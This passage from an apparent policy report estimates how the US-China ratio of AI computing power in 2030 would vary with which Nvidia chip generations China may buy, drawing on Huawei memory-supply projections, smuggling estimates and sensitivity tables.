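At $27,000 each, the $2.4 billion of licensed sales reported in Ya Libnan equals about 89,000 H200s. The 600,000 H200s are in storage in Hong Kong, so the third row shows what would happen if Beijing let them all in.

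The smuggling figure in the last row is probably too high for one year, because it is Epoch AI's median estimate for all the chips smuggled into China through 2025. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. IFP's rate of 4 percent implied about 700,000 in 2026 alone.

If both countries used FP4 wherever their chips allow it, the ratio in the first row would be about 34 instead of 25. This assumes Rubin provides about half of Nvidia's new computing power, which is roughly what Epoch AI's totals imply.

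Large H200 sales would also have changed the ratio less than IFP calculated. Two million H200s, the number in IFP's scenario with the weakest demand, would have left an American advantage of about 9 in FP8, or 7 with heavy smuggling, whereas IFP calculated 4.0. The advantage would have been larger because American companies received far more new computing power than IFP expected, while the H200s would have added the same amount to China's total. McGuire's three million H200s would have left the advantage at almost 7.

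Epoch AI's figures suggest that the world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with roughly 14 million in the United States and 2 million in China, a ratio of 7 to 1. The United States is adding new chips at a higher ratio than that, so its lead is growing. If few old chips go out of use, adding the new chips in the table gives an installed ratio between about 10 to 1 and 13 to 1 at the end of 2026. The lower end of that range would be just under the level at which Moolenaar wants sales to stop.

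## The compute ratio in 2030 under different lags

At the end of 2026, the United States will have roughly 10 to 13 times as much installed AI computing power as China. No published forecast appears to show how that ratio would differ in 2030 depending on which generation of Nvidia chips China may buy, but published growth rates and prices allow a rough illustration. In 2030 the United States would add about 19 times as much computing power as China if Nvidia sold China nothing, about 7 times as much if it sold chips one generation behind the frontier, and 6 times as much if it sold a cut-down version of its current chip.

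### What the published projections cover

Most projections stop in 2027 or 2028, and data on China is limited. The Federal Reserve (2026) charted the AI clusters that companies plan to build by 2030 but left out China because it had too little information about Chinese projects.

*Compute Forecast*, written for a scenario about Europe's AI industry, projects that by the end of the decade the United States will host roughly 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and China 15 percent, a ratio of 4.7 to 1. That is close to the split of 75 and 15 percent that *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found for large AI clusters in early 2025. *Compute Forecast* does not estimate how the ratio would change if American rules let different chips into China.

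The market research firm IDC projected China's total compute only to 2028. According to *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025), IDC expected it to grow from 1,037 exaFLOPS (quintillion operations per second, in FP16) at the end of 2025 to 2,782 in 2028. That is equivalent to growing from about 1.0 million H100s to 2.8 million, or 39 percent per year.

### Epoch AI's projection for Huawei

The most detailed projection comes from a September 2026 Epoch AI report on whether Huawei can catch up with Nvidia by 2030. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that Huawei's share could stay around 1 percent through 2028 if it has only Chinese-made HBM.

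The share falls because Huawei has relied on foreign memory. Only about 240,000 of its 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 use Chinese HBM. Half use slower memory, and the rest use stockpiled or smuggled HBM. The stockpile should run out this year.

Epoch AI works out Huawei's later production from the supply of memory:

1. It starts with SemiAnalysis's estimates of how many wafers CXMT, China's largest memory maker, will devote to HBM. These rise from 30,000 per month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028.
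2. It gives Huawei 75 percent of that memory in 2026 and 65 percent in 2028, as other Chinese chip designers claim more. It adds all the HBM from XMC, a smaller maker.
3. It allows for defects and for a five-month delay between starting a wafer and finishing a chip.
4. It converts the finished chips into H100-equivalents by their FP8 speed.

A similar calculation for Nvidia gives nearly 100 million H100-equivalents in 2028, compared with about 1 million for Huawei. The gap is the product of two factors, which move in opposite directions:

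| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei, using Chinese HBM only | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte of memory | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power | about 200 times | about 100 times |

China's memory shortage eases quickly in this projection, but Nvidia keeps getting more computing power out of each gigabyte. SMIC, which makes Huawei's processor dies, cannot buy the most advanced chipmaking machines, and Epoch AI expects TSMC to fit about twice as many transistors as SMIC into the same area through 2030. Huawei plans to compensate by stacking one layer of circuits on another, a technique it calls LogicFolding. The first Ascend chip to use it should arrive in 2030, two years after Nvidia's Feynman, which will reportedly be stacked too.

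The figure of 1 percent leaves out chips without HBM. If Huawei kept making 750,000 of those per year at their current speed, they would add about 380,000 H100-equivalents, and Huawei would still be below 1.5 percent of Nvidia's output in 2028. Epoch AI calculates that smuggling in ten times Huawei's domestic HBM supply, at a cost of over $40 billion, would raise its output to only 11 percent of Nvidia's. Huawei's share is higher in memory bandwidth, rising from 1.4 percent in 2026 to 3.2 percent in 2028.

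For 2030, Epoch AI gives only a rough scenario, with optimistic assumptions about memory. China's memory makers would start 2 million wafers per month and use 30 percent of them for HBM, 18 times as many as at the end of 2026. Huawei could then make chips equivalent to 12 to 18 million H100s. That would be 12 to 18 percent of what Nvidia should produce in 2028, and a smaller share of what it produces in 2030.

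McGuire reached a similar result with a different method. He multiplied estimated chip numbers by the speeds on each company's roadmap, which put Huawei's output of computing power at 1 percent of Nvidia's in 2027, or 2 percent if Huawei made four million chips. *Escape Velocity*, by the consultancy Futurum, is more optimistic about Chinese memory and expects China to stop depending on foreign suppliers for the newest class of HBM by 2028. Even if that happened, Nvidia would get about nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte of memory that year.

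### How fast computing power and spending are growing

The AI computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, so it doubles about every nine months. It grew roughly 6-fold in 2023, and Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, though they are not statistically significant. Epoch AI's forecast for Nvidia alone implies growth of about 2.1-fold per year, from 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to nearly 100 million in 2028.

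Spending on computing is growing quickly in the United States. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on it in the third quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Anthropic's computing costs are growing 4-fold per year and OpenAI's 3-fold. IFP reports that Nvidia expects to sell at least $1 trillion of Blackwell and Rubin chips through 2027 and still be unable to meet demand.

In December 2025, McGuire wrote that American cloud companies were investing seven times as much in AI data centers as their Chinese competitors. He cited a Goldman Sachs projection that the ratio would reach nine by 2027 because Chinese spending would hardly grow. That projection may be out of date. The research firm TrendForce expected China's market for high-end AI chips to grow by more than 60 percent in 2026, according to *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* in Tom's Hardware.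 Chinese companies have since reportedly ordered $70 billion worth of Nvidia's workstation cards.

McGuire argues that Chinese companies spend little mainly because they cannot get enough chips. If he is right, the spending ratio is partly a result of export controls and would fall if the United States relaxed them, so any forecast to 2030 has to account for export policy.

### A formula for imported chips

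If Chinese companies used only imported chips, the American advantage would depend on how much each country spends and how much computing power each dollar buys:

ratio = (American spending ÷ Chinese spending) × g^n

In this formula, n is the lag in generations and g is the price-performance gain per generation, the factor by which each new generation increases the computing power a dollar buys. The formula and the calculations based on it are this report's own illustration, not a published forecast.

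IFP estimates that the H200 has about 70 percent of the B300's price-performance for training in FP8, which gives g = 1 / 0.7 = 1.43. The table uses this figure and two higher ones, all with American spending at seven times Chinese spending.

| Generations behind | g = 1.43 | g = 2.1 | g = 2.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| 2 | 14 | 31 | 55 |
| 3 | 20 | 65 | 154 |
| 4 | 29 | 136 | 430 |

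Feynman should be the main American chip in 2030 if Nvidia keeps to its roadmap. Rubin would then be one generation behind, Blackwell two and the H200 three. Epoch AI thinks Feynman's successor could begin shipping by the end of that year, which would put the H200 four generations behind.

The value of 2.1 is based on release prices. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, list each chip's 16-bit speed per dollar at release, in billions of operations per second: 6.7 for the V100, 13 for the A100, 22 for the H100 and about 64 for the B200. That is a 9.6-fold gain over three generations, or 2.1-fold per generation. IFP's figure is lower because it uses rental prices from late 2025, when Hopper chips had become cheaper. Discounts on older chips partly offset the compute per dollar that buyers lose because of the lag.

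The value of 2.8 is the relative cost of matching a Blackwell cluster with H200s, assuming the Blackwell chips train in FP4 and get the 1.9-fold gain that Nvidia reported. If developers could use Blackwell's full FP4 speed, IFP estimates that the H200 would have only 20 percent of Blackwell's price-performance, which would make g 5.

But the last column applies the FP4 gain again for each generation, which makes no sense because Nvidia moved from FP8 to FP4 only once, between Hopper and Blackwell. A Chinese company with Blackwell or Rubin chips in 2030 would also have FP4, and only a company restricted to the H200 would miss the gain. With g at 1.43, the ratio for an H200 three generations behind is therefore 20 × 1.9, or about 39, not 154.

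The right value of g also depends on the workload. It is higher for running large models, because the newest chips have faster memory and can be linked in racks of 72. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold.

### Five cases for 2030

China does not depend only on imported Nvidia chips. A fuller estimate has to add the chips it makes, rents abroad and smuggles. It needs these assumptions, with amounts in H100-equivalents:

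- American purchases double every year from 27.4 million in 2026, reaching 438 million in 2030. This is slightly slower than Epoch AI's forecast for Nvidia. If each new generation offers 2.1 times as much per dollar, American companies would have to spend about 3.6 times as much in 2030 as in 2026.
- When sales are legal, Chinese companies spend a seventh as much on Nvidia chips as American companies spend on AI chips.
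- Chinese chipmakers produce 10 million in 2030. This assumes that HBM capacity grows tenfold from the end of 2026, which Epoch AI considers reasonable for CXMT, instead of 18-fold as in its optimistic scenario. It also assumes that Huawei makes 80 percent of China's total.
- Rented and smuggled chips come to 3 percent of American purchases, or 13 million in 2030.

The last assumption is the least certain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated in 2026 that China had access to 2.8 million H100-equivalents. About 1 million of these were rented abroad and 450,000 were smuggled, together 7 percent of a world total of 20 million. The November 2026 rule on foreign data centers should reduce the rented amount, so 3 percent assumes fairly effective enforcement.

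If China could buy chips one generation behind the frontier, the calculation for 2030 would be:

- Nvidia chips: 438 / (7 × 1.43) = 44 million
- all Chinese sources: 44 + 10 + 13 = 67 million
- American advantage: 438 / 67 = 6.6

The H200 case includes the 1.9-fold FP4 gain, because most developers will probably be using FP4 by 2030. The cut-down chip has no generational lag, but a matching cluster costs 1.24 times as much, as it did for the B30A.

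| What Nvidia may sell to China | Nvidia chips bought in 2030, million H100-equivalents | New-chip ratio, g = 1.43 | New-chip ratio, g = 2.1 | Installed ratio, g = 1.43 | Installed ratio, g = 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 19 | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| H200 only | 11 | 13 | 16 | 14 | 17 |
| Chips two generations behind | 31 | 8.2 | 12 | 9.5 | 13 |
| Chips one generation behind | 44 | 6.6 | 8.3 | 7.8 | 9.6 |
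| A cut-down current chip | 50 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 7.2 | 7.2 |

The second column uses g = 1.43. The installed ratios count everything each country has at the end of 2030, and they assume that:

- the United States starts 2027 with 41 million H100-equivalents and adds 822 million in four years
- China starts with 4 million, including those it rents, and by the end of 2030 has 45 million without buying any from Nvidia
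- Nvidia's sales to China take place in 2029 and 2030, after the likely end of Congress's proposed ban
- neither country retires its old chips

The ratios for all installed chips stay close to the ratios for new chips because recent purchases make up most of the total. About half of the American chips in use at the end of 2030 would have arrived that year, and three quarters in 2029 or 2030. Even a large imbalance in today's stock would hardly matter by then, and neither would the 600,000 H200s in storage in Hong Kong.

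With g at 1.43, the ratio changes most between selling only the H200 and selling Blackwell. The choice between a chip two generations behind and a cut-down current chip matters less, changing the new-chip ratio from 8.2 to 6.0. A lag makes each Chinese dollar buy less, but even without one, China's budget limits its purchases to a seventh of the American total. If old chips stay expensive, the lag matters much more, and the United States would have twice the advantage if it sold chips two generations behind instead of a cut-down current chip.

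*Compute Forecast's* ratio of 4.7 to 1 is lower than the ratio in any of these cases. To reach it, China would need about 180 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2030, four times what it has in the case without Nvidia sales.

### What moves the result most

The table below gives the compute ratio for new chips in 2030, changing one assumption at a time. The value of g is 1.43 except in rows that change it.

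| Changed assumption | Nothing sold | Chips one generation behind |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 6.6 |
| Chinese spending on Nvidia chips doubles | 19 | 4.0 |
| American spending is nine times Chinese spending | 19 | 7.7 |
| Half of the Chinese budget goes to Chinese-made chips | 19 | 9.7 |
| Old chips do not get cheaper (g = 2.1) | 19 | 8.3 |
| Chinese chipmakers produce 19 million H100-equivalents | 14 | 5.8 |
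| Chinese chipmakers produce 2 million | 29 | 7.4 |
| Rented and smuggled chips are 7 percent of American purchases | 11 | 5.2 |
| Rented and smuggled chips are 1 percent | 30 | 7.5 |
| American purchases stop growing in 2028 | 8.3 | 4.5 |

#### Chinese spending

When sales are allowed, Chinese spending affects the compute ratio more than the lag does. If Chinese companies doubled their budget once they could buy better chips, the ratio for chips one generation behind would fall from 6.6 to 4.0. Moving from chips two generations behind to chips one generation behind lowers the ratio less, from 8.2 to 6.6.

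China could plausibly double its spending. If it spent a seventh as much as the United States, and a quarter of the chips not going to China went to American partners, as IFP assumed, China would account for about 10 percent of world spending. Doubling its budget would raise that share to about 18 percent, which is still below the 20 to 25 percent of Nvidia's revenue that China provided before the 2022 controls, according to McGuire.

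This means a small lag reduces the American lead by more than the formula implies. A newer chip gives China more computing power per dollar and may also lead Chinese companies to spend more, and these two effects multiply.

Beijing could keep the ratio higher by limiting purchases of Nvidia chips. Analysts at Bernstein estimated that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market could fall from 66 percent in 2024 to roughly 8 percent in the coming years, according to Tom's Hardware. If 8 percent of the budget in the illustration went to Nvidia, the ratio for chips one generation behind would be 16, close to the 19 with no sales.

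#### Volume caps and production

A cap on quantity can matter more than the choice of chip. The January 2026 rule allows China about 890,000 to two million H200s, depending on the estimate, but in the H200 case above, China buys 11 million in 2030 alone. Even if China bought the full two million that year, the ratio would be 17 instead of 13.

The same cap, at half of American purchases, would not limit Chinese purchases of a newer chip in 2030. In the illustration, American purchases in 2027 and 2028 total about 165 million H100-equivalents. If Nvidia makes 63 percent of that and nearly all of Nvidia's share is Rubin, the cap would be 52 million. Chinese companies would want only 44 million in 2030.

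A cap on total computing power would apply to chips of any generation. If officials wanted the United States to add ten times as much computing power as China in 2030, China could add 44 million H100-equivalents. It would get 23 million of those without Nvidia, so Nvidia could supply the other 21 million. Newer chips would let Chinese companies reach the limit for less money but would not raise it.

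Manufacturing capacity also limits purchases, and older chips reach that limit sooner. The purchases in the table equal 11 million H200s, 12 million B300s or 5 million Rubin chips in 2030. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million AI chips of all kinds in 2026. Nvidia could hardly make 11 million H200s while also supplying American customers with Feynman chips, and making 12 million B300s would be nearly as hard, so the ratios for long lags are probably too low.

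By May 2026, chip production was limiting the growth of AI computing power, according to CNAS (2026). If that is still true in 2030, each sale to China will also reduce what other customers can buy. If the United States bore three quarters of that loss, as IFP assumes, the ratio for chips one generation behind would be 6.1 instead of 6.6. The loss would be larger if older chips needed more memory for the same computing power.

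#### The price of old chips

The effect of a long lag on the compute ratio depends on the price of old chips. If China gets chips two generations behind the frontier, the American compute advantage in 2030 is 8.2 at the lower value of g, which reflects discounts, and 12 at the higher value, which is based on release prices.

Nvidia might set a low price, because Americans would not want many two-generation-old chips and a low price could bring in sales it would otherwise lose. But it could also charge a high price, because Chinese buyers would have few alternatives, as the high unofficial prices for H200 servers in October 2026 suggest. The US government's 25 percent tariff also adds to the cost unless Nvidia absorbs it.

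If Nvidia cut Rubin's price enough that it gave as much computing power per dollar as Feynman, g would be 1. The ratio for chips one generation behind would then be 5.1, slightly lower than the ratio for the cut-down current chip, which has extra networking costs.

#### Huawei's memory and other sources

Chinese production affects the ratio most if Nvidia sells nothing. The table's figure of 19 million combines the middle of Epoch AI's optimistic range for Huawei with output from other Chinese chipmakers, which makes up a fifth of the national total. This figure lowers the ratio from 19 to 14. The low figure of 2 million, which would mean that Chinese memory production hardly improved after 2028, raises it to 29. If Nvidia sells chips one generation behind, the ratio varies only from 5.8 to 7.4 over the same range of production.

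China would have to make about 54 million H100-equivalents in 2030 to match what it would gain from buying chips one generation behind. That is more than twice the top of the optimistic range, even when that range includes the other Chinese chipmakers. Chinese production could have as much effect as export policy only if several of Epoch AI's assumptions, about both dies and memory, were wrong at once.

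Over the ranges in the table, rented and smuggled chips affect the compute ratio more than Chinese production does. Their number grows with American purchases because the foreign data centers buy the same chips. If Nvidia sells nothing to China, a rule that reduces them from 7 to 1 percent of American purchases would raise the American advantage from 11-fold to 30-fold. Refusing exports without enforcing the rule on foreign data centers would achieve much less.

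If American purchases stopped growing in 2028, the ratio without sales to China would be 8.3. A slowdown in American spending could therefore narrow the gap by about as much as allowing China to buy Blackwell.

### National totals and the largest training run

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (May 2025) predicted that Chinese models would match American ones that year, although the United States had far more total computing power. Both could be true because the size of the largest training run depends on how many chips one developer can use together. A country's total also includes the chips used by other companies, for experiments and for serving users.

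CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that concentration matters, because China needs only enough chips in one place for one laboratory to keep up. In an example from AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, China holds 15 percent of the world's computing power and gathers 10 percent of the world total in a single national project, while the leading American company has 15 to 20 percent. The American company then has only 1.5 to 2 times as much computing power as the Chinese project.

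The same reasoning applies to 2030. Suppose China puts two thirds of its installed computing power into one project, as in that example, and the leading American company has a fifth of the American total:

| | National ratio | Chinese project, million H100-equivalents | Leading American company | Project ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing sold | 19 | 30 | 173 | 5.8 |
| Chips one generation behind | 7.8 | 74 | 173 | 2.3 |

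Concentration reduces the American advantage by a factor of about 3.3 in both cases. But the Chinese project is harder to assemble when Nvidia sells nothing, because more than half of China's computing power would then be rented or smuggled. The November 2026 rule limits each foreign site to the equivalent of about 758 H200s without a license. Developers can run finished models on scattered chips like these but would struggle to use them for one large training run.

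So far, China has not concentrated its chips to this degree. Alibaba's Zhangbei site, the largest Chinese site in Epoch AI's June 2026 data, had 130,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 2, built by SpaceX's AI division, was planned to have 1.1 million in July. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 and will have 141,000 in early 2028. Meta plans to have 3.7 million at its Hyperion site by then, 26 times as many. China may have large sites that outsiders have not found, and the Federal Reserve treats its figures for verified Chinese systems as a lower bound.

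Developers can also split a training run among several sites, so the size of the largest site is a poor guide to the size of the largest run. CSIS cites reports that Chinese developers already do this. Splitting a run makes training slower unless the sites have fast links and the developer finds ways to exchange data less often.

The generational lag matters more for a single training run than for a national total, because it determines how many chips have to work together. A cluster of 30 million H100-equivalents would take 30 million H200s, 12 million B300s or 3.4 million Rubin chips. These clusters are equal in the national ratio but very different for one training run, since communication between chips may start to slow training in clusters of well over 100,000 chips.

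Keeping up may also require a minimum amount of compute. According to Epoch AI, the largest training runs have grown about 5-fold per year since 2020, and the largest known is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. If runs kept growing at that rate from Grok 4's release in mid-2025, the largest run in mid-2030 would be 3,125 times as big, or about 1.6 × 10^30 operations. An H100 working at 40 percent of its FP8 speed performs about 6.8 × 10^21 operations in 100 days, so completing the run in that time would take roughly 230 million H100-equivalents.

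China would have far fewer than that in all five cases, even at the end of the year. The leading American company in the example would not have enough either, so the trend will probably slow before 2030. At McGuire's rate of 4.2-fold per year, the run would need about 95 million, which the American company could have by the end of the year. That is more than twice the stock China would have if Nvidia sold it nothing, and most of the stock it would have if it could buy chips one generation behind.

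A developer with fewer chips can train for longer. A run that needs 95 million H100-equivalents for 100 days would need about 32 million for 300 days, which is close to what the Chinese project has without any Nvidia sales. The longer run would finish more than six months after an American run that started on the same day.
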